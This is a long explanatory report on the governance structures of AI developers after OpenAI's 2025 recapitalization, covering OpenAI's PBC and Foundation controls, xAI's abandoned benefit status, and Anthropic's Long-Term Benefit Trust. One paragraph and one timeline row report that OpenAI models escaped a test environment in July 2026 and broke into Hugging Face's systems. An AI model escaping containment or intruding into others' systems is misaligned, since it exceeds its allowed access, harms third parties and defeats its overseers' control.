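# How Other AI Developers Have Structured Their Missions Since OpenAI's Recapitalization

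## What did OpenAI's recapitalization settle, and what legal forms can an AI company choose?

Most companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are ordinary businesses in law. Shareholders own them, elect their directors and can expect those directors to look after the value of the shares. A handful have tried to bind themselves further by writing a public purpose into their founding documents or by giving people with no financial stake a say over who sits on the board. Mission-bound governance here means any legal arrangement meant to hold a company to a stated purpose besides profit.

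OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Investors and employees exchanged interests with capped profits for ordinary equity in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests. A charter is the certificate or articles of incorporation, the public document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules.

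Other developers made similar choices in the same years. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already given up its benefit-corporation status. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an outside body of trustees with a role in choosing its board, and it rewrote its charter for a stock-market listing in 2026. Several labs founded since 2024 had to choose their first legal form.

### What OpenAI was, and what it became

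OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help scale up its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The subsidiary was a limited liability company whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap, with anything above the cap belonging to the nonprofit. Its operating agreement put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The nonprofit's board also kept the right to govern AGI if OpenAI ever built it, and Microsoft, the main corporate backer, had no license to AGI technology. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and had a claim on roughly 49% of profits.

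In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. A typical public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while a separate nonprofit, with a stake that press reports put at about $30 billion, would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The announcement described the PBC as "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai", but xAI had dropped that status a year earlier.

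The recapitalization left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, now including AGI models, as Fortune (2025) reported.

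OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the recapitalization as a simplification that gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The most detailed critical account is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups who had campaigned against the plan. They called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but still a loss for the public. The nonprofit gave up its claim to above-cap profits, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the old caps or the new warrant for outsiders to judge whether the trade was fair. They also worried that a warrant tied to a tenfold rise gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution.

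The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N common stock, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N shares carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them at any time. The PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the two-thirds threshold counts all shares and the Foundation votes against removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining stock would have to agree. That percentage falls a little each time a new share issue dilutes the Foundation's stake.

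Removing the chief executive also became harder. Bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough. An expert witness in Musk's lawsuit revealed the change, and outlets such as the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reported the witness's analysis (*OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026).

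### What the attorneys general asked for

Neither state formally approved the recapitalization. Each attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions. Their standing to set conditions came from the nonprofit: in Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and in California the office supervises charitable assets. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her terms. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, set out a closely matching set. The main ones are these:

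- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove PBC directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the PBC's mission is identical to the Foundation's.
- On safety and security issues, PBC directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. It can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC board but can observe its meetings.
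- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of director-electing stock, or amend the charter in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director besides Kolter must serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and a majority of its directors must be independent.

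The second condition matters most because it changes the law that would otherwise apply to a PBC, but its scope is unclear. Neither agreement defines "safety and security issues" precisely, and the committee's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Lobbying, for example, could set commercial interests against the mission without clearly counting as a safety or security issue. The PBC must also publish and follow the OpenAI Charter, which is a 2018 statement of principles, not a corporate charter. It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. Because that promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, Not For Private Gain doubts that it binds the company.

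The Foundation could undo this arrangement by giving up its Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's own board. California gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its Class N rights, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. The memorandum gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court and argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. With few exceptions, those directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

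### Where the structure stands in late 2026

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its main early funders, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had betrayed a charity. He wanted the court to unwind the recapitalization, remove chief executive Sam Altman and award damages that press accounts put at $79 billion to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk complained afterwards that the court had never ruled on the merits, as Free Press Journal reported in *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and he was right. The verdict left the new structure in place without deciding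 whether OpenAI had been entitled to adopt it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and an antitrust question in the case remained open.

As of early September 2026, the PBC had not amended its charter and the Foundation still held its Class N stock, according to a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The public does not know which models were delayed or why.

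In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of that incident, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. They found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive. These critics relied on public information, and they concede that much of the evidence that would settle the matter is private. For example, it is not publicly known what OpenAI told the committee before the attack.

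On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website hostile to the company, accepts that this met the condition on board overlap about six weeks before the deadline, but points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The California memorandum had referred to a "current" Foundation director leaving the PBC board, whereas OpenAI appointed a new Foundation director.

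California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta's suit accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which a state can also bring against companies that no nonprofit controls.

OpenAI has not listed its shares. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027. The Class N rights could next change at a listing, and the critics have asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that those rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive it.

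### The legal forms on offer

An AI company that incorporates in the United States is by default an ordinary for-profit corporation, with no public benefit in its charter and no outside body that picks directors. Delaware courts defer to business decisions that directors make in good faith and on adequate information, so a board can spend heavily on safety, or hold back a product, if it believes the company will be better off in the long run. But it cannot openly rank another purpose above the shareholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery set that limit in 2010 in *eBay v. Newmark*, when it struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture.

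Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2013, under Subchapter XV of its General Corporation Law (Title 8 of the Delaware Code, sections 361 to 368). Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not put the public benefit first. A director meets the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Not For Private Gain therefore argued in May 2025 that a PBC with default terms would be a step down for OpenAI, whose old operating agreement had put the mission first. For the same reason, the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions had to be written into the new charter.

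Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Section 365 gives no claim to the public that the benefit is supposed to serve, and section 367 lets stockholders sue only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold becomes the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion, which very few holders have, but a small fund could meet the $2 million threshold after a listing. Winning damages would still be hard. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance properly is not treated, for liability purposes, as having acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the standard clauses that shield directors from damages cover the failure.

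Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use a third-party standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI's duty to report publicly every year comes from the attorneys general.

A PBC can also give up its PBC status. Until 2020, this required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. The legislature then repealed that rule, so the change now follows the ordinary procedure for charter amendments in section 242, in which the board proposes it and a majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter or give a particular shareholder a veto, as OpenAI did for the Foundation.

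Nevada has its own version, the benefit corporation, under chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes. xAI took this form at its founding.

| | Delaware PBC (Title 8, sections 361–368) | Nevada benefit corporation (Revised Statutes, chapter 78B) |
|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | One or more specific public benefits, named in the charter | A general public benefit to society and the environment, assessed against a third party's standard; specific benefits are optional |
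| Vote to drop the status | Simple majority of outstanding voting stock (two-thirds before 2020) | Two-thirds of each class and series of shares, each voting separately |
| Report | At least every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to stockholders and the public |

On paper, Nevada's benefit form is harder to leave and more visible to outsiders, but the developer that left its benefit form was the Nevada one. A two-thirds vote requirement does very little to restrain a company when a founder and a few allies hold most of the stock, though it does restrain one with scattered shareholders.

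The remaining two devices deal with who holds power, and a company can add either to any of the forms above. A purpose trust exists to achieve a stated purpose instead of to benefit named people. Because it has no beneficiaries who can take a careless trustee to court, Delaware's trust law (Title 12, section 3556) allows the trust document, or failing that a court, to appoint someone to enforce it. Trustees affect a company only through the shares they hold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects some of the company's directors because it owns a class of stock that carries that right.

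Super-voting rights give the holder of a share or board seat votes out of proportion to economic ownership. Delaware law lets a charter create them in almost any pattern. Technology founders have long used them to keep control after selling most of the equity; Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares in Meta are a familiar example. OpenAI's Class N stock relies on the same freedom to separate votes from ownership, but its holder is a nonprofit rather than a founder. Because super-voting rights protect whatever their holder wants, their value to a mission commitment depends more on who holds them, and on the terms for selling or surrendering the shares, than on the number of votes.

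### Timeline

xAI's exit from its benefit form, the design of Anthropic's Trust and the founding of two prominent new labs all came before the recapitalization closed. From December 2024 onward, though, anyone choosing a structure could see what OpenAI was proposing, and from May 2025 that its nonprofit would probably stay in control.

| Date | Event | Relative to 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation | Before |
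| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Before |
| 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI over its nonprofit mission | Before |
| By May 2024 | xAI ends its benefit-corporation status | Before |
| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners announce Safe Superintelligence | Before |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general opens her review of OpenAI's plans | Before |
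| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes a PBC outside the nonprofit's control | Before |
| February 2025 | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, launches Thinking Machines Lab | Before |
| May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control | Before |
| 27 October 2025 | California's memorandum with OpenAI | Before, by a day |
| **28 October 2025** | **OpenAI completes the recapitalization; Delaware issues its Statement of No Objection** | **Same day** |
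| February 2026 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquires xAI | After |
| 18 May 2026 | Musk loses his case against OpenAI on time limits | After |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems | After |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano becomes the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board | After |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over its safeguards | After |
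| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market | After |

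## How did xAI stop being a benefit corporation?

xAI gave up its benefit status on 9 May 2024, about 17 months before OpenAI's recapitalization closed. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI made no announcement, and although the paperwork sat in Nevada's public records, 15 months went by before a news organization reported it. During those months Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing.

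### Fourteen months with a benefit clause

Musk formed X.AI Corp., the company behind the Grok chatbot, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal dated 14 April, lists two filings from the first day, for-profit articles of incorporation and an initial list of officers and directors. The portal lists the company under chapter 78 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which covers corporations generally. A Nevada benefit corporation is an ordinary corporation whose articles contain a benefit clause, so this listing doesn't rule one out. According to press accounts, the company had the clause from its founding, and the portal shows no amendment up to mid-April 2023.

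The Information, a technology outlet, reported near the end of 2023 that xAI was a benefit corporation. The Decoder quoted xAI's stated purpose, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording follows Nevada's statutory definition of a general public benefit almost exactly, and a company in any industry could adopt it unchanged. It mentions neither AI nor safety. By comparison, the mission of OpenAI's PBC mentions artificial general intelligence and specifies who should benefit from it.

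The move gave xAI the same legal form as Anthropic, which was also a PBC, but not OpenAI, where a nonprofit still controlled a capped-profit subsidiary. The Decoder wrote that it mirrored the structures of both. xAI had recently disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, so its managers apparently did not expect PBC status to deter investors.

### What ended in law

| | Before 9 May 2024 | After |
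|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general public benefit as well as profit | Any lawful business |
| Directors' duty | Must consider effects on employees, customers, society and the environment | May consider those effects, but need not |
| Reporting | A yearly assessment against a third party's standard, for stockholders and the public | No report on social or environmental performance |
| Who could sue over the benefit | A director or a large stockholder | Nobody |

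When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation on 9 May 2024, its directors went from being required to consider a list of interests to being allowed to consider them, which is a smaller change than it looks. Nevada's benefit statute ranked none of those interests above profit, so a board could comply by discussing the neighbors and then choosing the most profitable course. The state's general corporate statute already lets the directors of any company consider employees, customers and the wider community.

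The duty to report annually on its social and environmental effects was more concrete, because an outsider can easily check whether a company has published a report. xAI apparently never published one while it held the status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes the CNBC investigation that broke the story in August 2025. The company held the status for only 14 months, so the missing document is probably a single report covering 2023. The statute lets a company assess itself using a standard written by a third party, so it does not require the yearly outside assessment that The Decoder had described.

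Almost no one could enforce xAI's promise, even after an obvious breach. When the benefit status first became news, a Gizmodo article, in a copy on the mirror site Gizmode, explained that only a director or a large shareholder could bring a claim, through what the statute calls a benefit enforcement proceeding. Musk was chief executive and a director throughout, so the people with standing were Musk, his fellow directors and large investors in his company. None of them is known to have brought a claim.

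Each class of stock votes separately on giving up Nevada benefit corporation status, so Musk would have needed outside investors' agreement if they held their own class of shares by then. The public had no vote and no right to advance notice.

xAI did not respond to questions about the change when the story came out, and neither the company nor Musk appears to have explained it since. Dropping the status meant xAI no longer had to produce an annual report and removed one possible ground for a shareholder suit, but there is no evidence that either was the motive.

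CNBC reported, according to MediaPost, that xAI then started running dozens of gas turbines in June 2024 to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company and its supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had promised pollution controls, but these were not in place as of August 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused xAI of violating the Clean Air Act.

The legal connection between xAI's dropping benefit status and its gas turbines is weak, though the timing looks bad. Keeping the status would not have stopped the turbines, since a benefit corporation can run them too. But xAI's directors would have had to consider the people living nearby, and its report on 2024, when the turbines were running, would have had to assess its environmental performance. That would have been useful to residents. The Clean Air Act applies to every company regardless of its charter, and private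 citizens can sue under it, which they could not have done under Nevada's benefit statute.

### The mistake that lasted a year

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. The all-stock deal valued X at $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk explained it by saying the two companies' futures were "intertwined". He became president, treasurer and chief executive of the merged business, with a seat on its board. xAI did not use the merger to restore the benefit clause, even though the companies were already rewriting their legal arrangements.

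By then, most people writing about xAI assumed the clause was still there, as OpenAI did in its May 2025 announcement. Fortune (2025) listed xAI beside Anthropic as a company that had chosen to incorporate as a PBC. xAI was founded as one, but the description was a year out of date.

The same month, Marc Toberoff, who represented Musk against OpenAI, described xAI in a filing as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI". CNBC concluded that xAI had dropped that status so secretively that even Musk's attorney seemed not to know. Toberoff was more likely mistaken than lying, because anyone could check the claim against Nevada's records and OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to. Still, the mistake was convenient for Musk, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a public purpose and the filing presented his own AI company as legally committed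 to one.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small New York nonprofit, found the Nevada filings. LASST looks for court cases in which a legal brief or a precedent could affect how AI develops, and it says it routinely requests records from federal and state agencies. Finding the filings required no special access.

### The charge of hypocrisy

LASST accused xAI of using the benefit status for publicity and then abandoning it, according to a video summary on Dailymotion. The known facts are consistent with the accusation: xAI received favorable comparisons with Anthropic in late 2023, apparently published no report, dropped the status without an announcement and let others go on crediting it with a commitment it no longer had. But these facts don't prove what Musk intended in March 2023, because a founder who meant the clause sincerely and later found it a nuisance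 might have acted the same way.

Musk's lawsuit made the charge much stronger, because in the same month that xAI dropped its commitment to the public, he was asking a court to punish OpenAI for loosening its own. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, pressed the broader point when Musk testified in the spring of 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports that Savitt got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink (his brain-implant company) and xAI are all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not released its most current models as open source. Savitt also brought up an offer that Musk and several for-profit investors made for OpenAI's assets on 10 February 2025, implying that Musk would have run those assets for profit himself.

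Savitt then asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. Musk answered, "I did. I created OpenAI," and asked why he would create another one.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk repeatedly told jurors he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one. This is the closest he has come to defending xAI's change. The law recognizes the distinction. Donors gave money to OpenAI as a charity, and a state attorney general can enforce restrictions on charitable assets. xAI's investors bought shares in a business, so no donor lost anything when the company dropped its benefit clause.

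The defense addresses the complaint that xAI was a for-profit company, but it doesn't explain why a company with no objection to being an ordinary business adopted a public-benefit label, why it then dropped the label, or why Musk's lawyer was still using it a year later. Musk also conceded part of the argument about safety. He testified that for-profit operation "creates some safety risk" for an AI company, and he said yes when Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk.

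Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made two remarks that bear on whether Musk was being hypocritical, though neither was about xAI's benefit status. While the lawyers argued over whether jurors should hear about the risk of human extinction, she told Musk's side that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite those risks, according to Fortune (2026). She also called it "ironic" that he was developing the same technology. Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not address how xAI compares with OpenAI.

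Another defense, made more often by commentators than by Musk, is that benefit corporation status in Nevada required very little of xAI. The Gizmodo article argued this before anyone knew xAI would give up the status, and critics in the Dailymotion summary made the related complaint that Nevada law generally shields companies from their shareholders. If they are right, the public lost almost nothing enforceable in May 2024. But this argument helps the critics as much as it helps xAI, because a label that requires very little of a company is mainly useful as publicity, which is what LASST said it was. The missing report seems a better basis for criticism, because reporting was the one duty that did not depend on anyone's judgment, and xAI seems not to have met it.

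### Absorption into SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal Musk presented as a way to build data centers in space. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) notes that Nevada records listed SpaceX as xAI's "managing member" the same day, a term used for limited liability companies, which have members instead of stockholders. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, confirms that xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., became X.AI Holdings LLC. Nevada's benefit-corporation chapter covers corporations, so the old benefit-corporation clause would not have carried over automatically even if it had survived until 2026.

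xAI needed money. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also looking at it because Grok had spread sexualized images. In January 2026 Tesla had bought $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock, so Tesla's shareholders found themselves with an interest in a SpaceX subsidiary a month later.

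Musk controlled both companies in each merger, and SpaceX accounts for the X and xAI deals as transactions between "entities under common control". His control matters more for xAI's mission than the change of legal form, because after February 2026 SpaceX's shareholders had the say over xAI's purpose, and Musk held most of their votes.

### Who controls the company now

SpaceX sold shares at $135 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It raised about $85.7 billion from roughly 639 million shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, as is Tesla, which Musk moved there after a Delaware court struck down his pay package. Delaware's Supreme Court later reinstated the package.

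SpaceX's Class A stock, which the public can buy, carries one vote a share, and its Class B stock carries ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Musk would have 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the underwriting banks bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. Nearly all of those votes come from his Class B stock.

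Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* says that Musk holds around 94% of Class B. Those two figures imply that he owns about 42% of the shares and casts about twice that proportion of the votes. He controlled roughly 85% of the votes before the listing, so raising $85.7 billion from outsiders reduced his share of the votes by less than three percentage points.

This makes SpaceX a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder elects most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some stock-exchange governance rules, and SpaceX told investors that it intends to use the exemptions. Six of its eight directors are not executives, although one of the six, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on Tesla's board. Musk's Class B stock lets him choose a majority of the directors, and his share of the combined vote lets him choose the rest. He can choose that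 majority only while he holds most of Class B. He holds 94% of it, so he could sell a great deal before losing that power.

*Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes a provision in the filing that only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board. At other companies whose founders hold super-voting shares, the board can normally dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder can then replace the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, told the reporters that the SpaceX provision "is not common". Public pension funds objected in a letter before the listing, concluding that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026).

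Shareholders would also find it difficult to sue. Texas law lets a company block derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, unless the plaintiffs hold at least 3% of the stock, and SpaceX has adopted that limit. Mint reported that SpaceX was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion or more, which would make a 3% stake worth at least $45 billion. The Tesla shareholder who challenged Musk's pay package in Delaware held nine shares. Texas law also protects officers and directors from liability unless a plaintiff shows fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

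SpaceX's bylaws go further on other shareholder claims, including those under federal securities law, by sending them all to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the arbitration rules largely reproduce ordinary litigation, with judicial review as thorough as that of a Texas civil judgment, except that shareholders may not sue as a class. That is a serious loss for small investors, since few securities claims are worth bringing alone. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that the company was closing off "every possible avenue" for shareholder influence.

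In 2023, a large xAI stockholder who thought the company was neglecting its public benefit had a legal claim, at least in theory. A SpaceX shareholder with the same worry about Grok has no benefit clause to rely on, would need a $45 billion stake to bring a derivative suit, and could not outvote Musk on anything. SpaceX could not adopt a public benefit without Musk's support, and his votes alone would probably be enough to pass the change.

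### Whether any public-benefit language survives

Some mission language survives in SpaceX's prospectus, which describes Grok as "a core pillar of our mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe" through truth-seeking AI. This is closer to what Musk has always said xAI was for than the Nevada clause was. But the description appears in the glossary, where it explains a product name. It creates no duty for directors and no claim for shareholders to enforce, and SpaceX can change the wording whenever it likes. The prospectus cover identifies the company as a Texas corporation and does not mention a public benefit.

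The obligations that SpaceX lists for its AI business come from legislatures. Its prospectus names California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that may impose rules on safety, governance, transparency and incident reporting. It also describes air permits for natural gas turbines as an expense and a possible limit on the company's operations. A benefit report would have had to consider how the turbines affect people who live nearby.

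## How did Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and who could amend it before the listing?

xAI's benefit clause had almost nobody to enforce it. Anthropic's founders had planned for a similar gap in their own company two years before xAI existed. They had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and in 2021 they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for Series A, their first large funding round. The committee would later have a right to choose some of the company's directors. It was not due to choose anyone until 2023, so the company and its lawyers spent the time in between looking for holes in the design, and renamed it the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust received its stock in May 2023, when the Series C funding round closed. Anthropic published the design that September, about two years before OpenAI's recapitalization.

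### Why the founders wanted more than a PBC

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public benefit against stockholders' returns. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found in copies of the Delaware filings that the 2021 certificate of incorporation defined this benefit as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity".

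Anthropic argued in 2023 that the PBC form lets directors lawfully put public safety ahead of profit but doesn't change who can punish them. Stockholders still elect directors and can remove or sue them, and many companies pay directors in stock.

Anthropic explained this in terms of externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public can't. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, but also great benefits to health. It thought the law had not caught up. The larger those effects, the less it trusted a board that only stockholders could discipline.

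Anthropic held that safety research needs frontier models and that frontier models need revenue, so it did not claim that safety and profit usually conflict, and it saw no reason for the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The Trust was meant for rare, extreme choices, such as whether to test a new model thoroughly for catastrophic risks, or secure it against a hostile state's hackers, when skipping either step would get the product out first. A body with that role can appear inactive for years, which makes it hard to judge from outside.

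The argument shows why stockholder control might push a board toward profit, but not that people with no money at stake will choose better directors. They may be less informed or less attentive than investors with billions to lose. Anthropic seemed to accept that this was an open question. It called the Trust an experiment and declined to recommend it to other companies until it had seen the results.

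### How the Trust works

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest public account of the design. The three are not neutral, because they worked on the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel. John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and the other two are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its charter. Only the Trust holds this stock, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. The directors it elects sit on the same board as the others, and that board oversees the chief executive and makes the company's largest decisions. So the trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, but they can elect directors who might vote for a delay and remove directors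 who won't.

At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for investors in Series C and later rounds.

Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some major corporate actions. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the company's certificate from Delaware in 2024 and analysed it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under the certificate, from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman thought he would prefer a trigger of 2%, though he said he did not know what the downsides would be for the company. Five days is also very little time for trustees who have other jobs.

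A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid expense far out of proportion to the benefit.

The Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers so that the company strikes the balance Delaware law requires of directors at any public benefit corporation. They have no instruction like the rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on safety matters, and a trustee who tried to elect directors indifferent to profit might well breach the Trust's terms.

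The Trust is designed to have five voting trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. A sixth, administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. After that, the trustees elect their own successors, and they serve one-year terms so that their colleagues reassess them often. Before making an appointment, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. This gives the company a voice in who chooses its directors, though its lawyers describe the requirement as a duty to consult, not a veto.

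### From one director to a majority

The Trust was to start with one of five board seats, then gain a second and a third as Anthropic raised money or time passed. The founders said they went slowly because they wanted room to correct an untested structure and thought young companies work better with fewer people to consult.

The certificate calls the end of the phase-in the Final Phase-In Date. It is the earlier of the close of business on 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion in total. The 2027 date fits the company's promise that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust's record in 2026, gives the deadline as September 2027, apparently counting from the public announcement instead of the charter amendment. The funding condition was met first. The Final Phase-In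 Date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March 2024, when Amazon completed a $4 billion investment.

The Trust used these rights more slowly than it acquired them.

| Date | Event | Trust-elected directors on the board |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Planned date for the Trust's first director | 0 |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the Trust's election of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent; Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 4 |
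| July 2024 | The Trust can elect a second director | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | The Trust can elect a third, a majority of the five seats | 1 of 4 |
| 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joins | 3 of 6 |
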